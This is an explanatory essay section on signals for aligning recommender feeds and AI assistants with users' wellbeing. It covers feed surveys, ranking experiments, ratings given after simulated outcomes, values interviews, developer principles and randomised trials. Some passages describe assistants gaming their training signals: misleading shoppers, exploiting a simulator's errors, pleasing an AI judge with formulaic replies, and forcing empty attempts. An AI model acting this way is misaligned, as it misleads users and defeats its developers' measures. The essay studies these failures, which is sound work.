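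*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) calls the answers to its questionnaires "extremely sparse". It also reports that they correlate strongly with users' behaviour, and takes this as a sign that the questionnaires work. The correlation is somewhat reassuring, but a survey is useful only when some of its answers differ from what behaviour already showed.

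### How companies choose the question

Small changes in wording can change survey answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms struggle to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

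A company also has to decide which question to ask, and it may choose for its own reasons. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared three questions that Meta put to users in 18 countries, with around 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each. It tested how much the answers to each question helped a model predict whether the user would come back the next day.

| What the model knew | Correct predictions |
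|---|---|
| Past behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Also whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% |
| Also whether it matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| Also how likely the user was to return for more posts like it | 83.0% |

The researchers then added predicted answers to the last question to a platform's ranking. Users visited very slightly more often, skipped less and reported fewer posts, so the change seems to have improved the feed. But suppose a woman learns from one video how to fix her neighbour's bicycle. She may say that the video was completely worth her time but that she is unlikely to return for more. The second answer counts against the video, even though the first counts in its favour. If a company keeps only the questions that predict return visits, it will tend to discard those that could have helped it identify what return visits don't measure.

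None of these questions covers contribution, recognition or competence. A platform could ask someone who posted whether the replies made her feel appreciated, or ask a viewer whether he managed the repair. The question about the repair would have to come later, because viewers asked straight away might make the same mistake as the Harvard physics students and favour videos that make a repair look easy.

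### Six months of different feeds

Designers can also decide what a feed should promote, then measure how it affects the people who use it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The 9,386 participants had installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove and add posts, and the researchers randomly assigned each person either the usual feeds or one of five alternatives. In one alternative, software moved posts up if they scored high on qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and moved insults and outrage down. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

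| Outcome | Average effect of the alternative feeds |
|---|---|
| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Wellbeing | No significant change |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The fall in hostility was small, but it would reverse about two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. The increase in time on X also suggests that a platform wouldn't always lose engagement by promoting something else.

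The null result for wellbeing is good evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a small one. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, so comparing just their final answers would give a margin of error of about ±0.07 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues reduced it by also using each person's earlier answers. Even so, staying off Facebook altogether for six weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations in the 2025 study by Allcott and colleagues, and a reordered feed would presumably do less. The extension also didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

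The wellbeing questions asked whether people had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and whether their days were full of things that interested them. They also weren't about the three goods, so a man who had started helping at a food bank might not score higher, since he could be more tired than before and no more cheerful. The index of experiences came closer, because it asked whether people had had a meaningful connection with others or learned something useful. Scores on it got slightly worse, but it also covered bad experiences, so we can't tell from the index alone whether people learned less or just saw more that upset them. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", and adds that the team had little chance to test the feeds on users first.

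The experiment's design was poorly suited to measuring recognition because it changed what only a few thousand scattered readers saw. If it moved a thoughtful post to the top of their feeds, the post's author would hardly have noticed the extra readers. Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms' long-running comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds have the same gap, since they measure effects on viewers but not on the people who write the posts. To find out whether a ranking gives people more recognition, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole groups of people who read each other's posts.

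None of the five feeds was designed to give people more chances to help others or learn a skill. The experiment shows that a less hostile feed doesn't make people noticeably happier within six months, but it didn't test a feed that puts, for example, a food bank's request for Saturday helpers at the top.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

Liang and colleagues got more truthful advice from assistants by delaying the ratings until shoppers knew what they would end up with. After the assistant gives its advice, another AI model simulates what the shopper buys and whether the purchase meets her needs. A rater sees this outcome before comparing the assistant's service with an alternative.

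The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant has said about the product. If the assistant falsely claims that a television has an 8K screen, the simulation will still show a screen that isn't 8K. A false claim therefore can't make the outcome look better, and the assistant gains only by leading the shopper to a better decision.

Liang and colleagues tested the resulting assistants with 200 people. Each participant had to shop for a product with a particular feature, could ask the assistant about the products, and then rated the assistant. The researchers then told buyers whether their product had the feature, asked for a second rating, and let buyers return the product.

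| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scored −1 if the person bought a product that lacked the feature, 0 if she bought nothing, and 1 if she bought the cheapest suitable product. A suitable product that cost more than necessary scored less than 1. A company that looked only at the first ratings would have narrowly preferred the assistant that left most of its customers with regrets.

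This is a large improvement, but learning is harder to simulate than a purchase. If the simulator wrongly showed students learning as much from reading an answer as from working one out, raters would go on preferring full answers, and training would teach the assistant to exploit the simulator's mistake. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough where consequences unfold over several stages.

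Raters also still compare two versions of the same service, so the value of having asked at all cancels out as before. A simulation includes only the people its designers thought of. If it leaves out the father, a rater who sees the daughter enjoying a better pie won't mark the assistant down for the call he didn't get.

### Telling an assistant what one wants

Behaviour is hard to interpret, but in one careful test, asking people to describe their preferences in words worked slightly worse than inferring them from choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 Americans to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. A pair might offer a certain $10 or an even chance of $25. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in new lotteries, and finally made those choices themselves. An agent's choice could determine their bonus,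 so they had a reason to write clearly.

An agent that saw only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of her later ones, compared with 71% for an agent that saw only her written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions. The instructions seem to have been less useful because of how people wrote them, since instructions that an AI model wrote after facing the same task worked about as well as the choices did.

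Results varied widely between people around the average. About half did better with choices, a quarter did better with instructions, and the rest did equally well with both. People were also poor judges of which suited them. When Ellis and Huang let participants pick an agent, participants chose the more accurate one no more often than if they had guessed.

This result supports revealed preference, but in a setting that suits it. Participants saw every option, knew the odds and were choosing only for themselves. The researchers scored the agents by how well they predicted later choices. If the statistics student wrote "give me hints" but kept asking for full answers, the agent given her past requests would score best, whether or not full answers were good for her.

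People also leave a lot out when asked to give an AI general instructions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted the model to voice unpopular views.

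The answers averaged only 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what was at the top of people's minds. Someone may therefore still care about a good she didn't mention. For example, hardly anyone would think to write that an assistant should leave her father something to explain.

Settings are another way to state a preference, but Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few per cent of users change them, apart from choosing whom to follow. They cite a Meta document from a court case about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. The share of people who would prefer like counts hidden may lie between those figures, but neither figure measures it.

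### Interviewing people about their values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used an interview to try to get past such first thoughts. They define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and cares about for its own sake. When you pick a restaurant for catching up with an old friend, you need it to be open, but you value being able to talk there.

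A chatbot asked participants how an assistant should answer a difficult question, such as what to do about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. One participant might begin by saying that children should obey. The chatbot would then ask her what good the rule protects, or about a time when she lived by it. It summed up her answers on a "values card", which lists what she pays attention to when she chooses. She could edit the card until it was right.

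To combine the cards, the researchers had an AI model write short stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, building up a "moral graph". They then ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links. It gives a value more credit when the arrows to it come from values that rank highly themselves. Suppose people think understanding why the boy resists is wiser than making him obey, and helping him find work he cares about is wiser still. The last value then gets some credit from the first comparison, even if nobody compared it with obedience directly.

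The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, using three questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. They report that 97% of participants arrived at a values card and 89% felt well represented. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, though no one had identified those people as experts. This could help capture contribution, because people who have looked after a dying parent know something about being needed that a rater comparing two answers may not.

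But Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to later work. Their trial shows that people approve of the process, not that the resulting advice would improve anyone's life. The AI model wrote the stories to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may sometimes have agreed because the story was persuasive. A company that trained on the graph could influence the outcome by choosing which stories to tell.

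*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider family of such methods, called "thick models of value". These would record people's reasons as well as their preferences, for instance that a woman values honesty because it makes trust possible. They would also set rules for what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. With such a record, a platform might distinguish a wish for connection from a habit of scrolling. The paper describes its approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

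### Principles that developers write

AI companies more often write their principles in ordinary language and use AI models to judge answers against them. Edelman and colleagues think plain text gives too little guidance. For example, if a student asks an assistant to complete a take-home exam, the instruction to "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions.

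The companies' documents are more specific than that. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. It accepts reliance that users would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but the constitution treats the case differently if she has said she wants to improve. By that standard, an assistant should at least offer the statistics student a hint. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, says the assistant should not flatter users. A section added in October 2025 says it should support users' ties with other people and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

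These principles apply even when no user has asked for them. But they describe what a company intends, and its models may behave differently. An AI judge that reads only the conversation is also easy to satisfy. An assistant could learn to end every reply to the widower by suggesting that he ring his sister. The judge would approve, but the widower would soon stop reading the suggestion.

### Measuring what happened

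Developers can measure consequences instead of guessing at them, as researchers did in the randomised trials with engineers, pupils and ChatGPT users. A company could run such a trial on two versions of its assistant and keep the one that leaves people more skilled or less lonely.

The main obstacle is the number of people required. A simple comparison needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations with the usual test.

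| Size of effect | Comparable finding | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Engineers' quiz scores with and without AI | 32 |
| 0.1 | Loneliness after two weeks without AI | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | More than most ranking changes do to wellbeing | 6,280 |

The last row uses Cunningham and colleagues' finding that changes in ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Researchers need fewer people if they also have earlier answers from each of them. But people drop out, and about 22% of those who installed the extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge answered its final survey. At that rate, a company would have to recruit more than 57,000 people to end up with two groups of 6,280.

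All that work would yield only one comparison between two versions, whereas Liang and colleagues trained even their small assistants on 10,000 comparisons. Trials can therefore help a company decide which version to release, but they are far too slow and expensive for training an assistant answer by answer.

Results may also change with time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook removed some measures of quality from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months. A company that stopped either test early would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its own business. Skills and friendships probably take longer to change than viewing habits.

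*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), which describes a news service built for experiments, says that almost nobody has studied how long a change in recommendations takes to have an effect. The service has to survey its readers before, during and after each study. Because the readers are unpaid volunteers, it asks only one question about each thing it measures.

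Developers could use occasional trials to find easily collected signals that track the outcome, and train on those. Suppose a trial showed that students who try a problem before seeing the answer do better on a test a month later. A developer could then reward the assistant whenever a student makes an attempt. But the assistant might learn to demand an attempt before answering, and students might learn to type a random number. Attempts would then rise without improving test scores, so the developer would have to repeat the trial from time to time.

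Narrow outcomes make better targets than broad ones. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works", because it could reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers but could hardly shift general wellbeing. This suggests that competence could be a good target, since a developer can measure it with a test that the student takes without the assistant's help. The test questions would have to vary, or the assistant would learn to prepare students for those particular questions.

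Contribution and recognition are harder to measure because the evidence lies with other people. Helpers underestimate how much good they do, so researchers would have to ask the people who were helped. Researchers would also have to assign whole families or workplaces to different versions of an assistant. Otherwise a trial would record that a daughter got a recipe from the assistant but miss that her father now has one less reason to expect her call. If a company trained its assistant to increase the esteem people report, the assistant might prompt colleagues to praise each other, and that praise would be worth less once everyone knew where it came from.

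The table matches these signals to the three goods. Most of the entries for contribution and recognition are possibilities that nobody has yet tested.

| Signal | Contribution | Recognition | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys in a feed | Could ask people whether help made a difference to them | Could ask authors whether they felt appreciated | Unreliable straight after a lesson, better weeks later |
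| Changed rankings | Could give requests for help more prominence | Need tests that include authors as well as readers | Could favour material that people learn from |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | Only if the simulation includes the people affected | Only if the simulation includes other people's opinions | Useful if the simulator predicts learning correctly |
| Written instructions and settings | People seldom think to mention it | Depends heavily on the default, as with hidden likes | Useful for people who know they want to learn |
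| Interviews about values | Can draw on people who know what being needed is like | Could show whose esteem matters to someone, and for what | Could separate wanting to learn from wanting to finish |
| Developers' principles | Can tell an assistant to send people to each other | Can discourage flattery but can't supply esteem | Can favour teaching when a user wants to improve |
| Measured outcomes | Need reports from the people who received help | Need reports from colleagues, friends or family | The best signal, through tests without the assistant |
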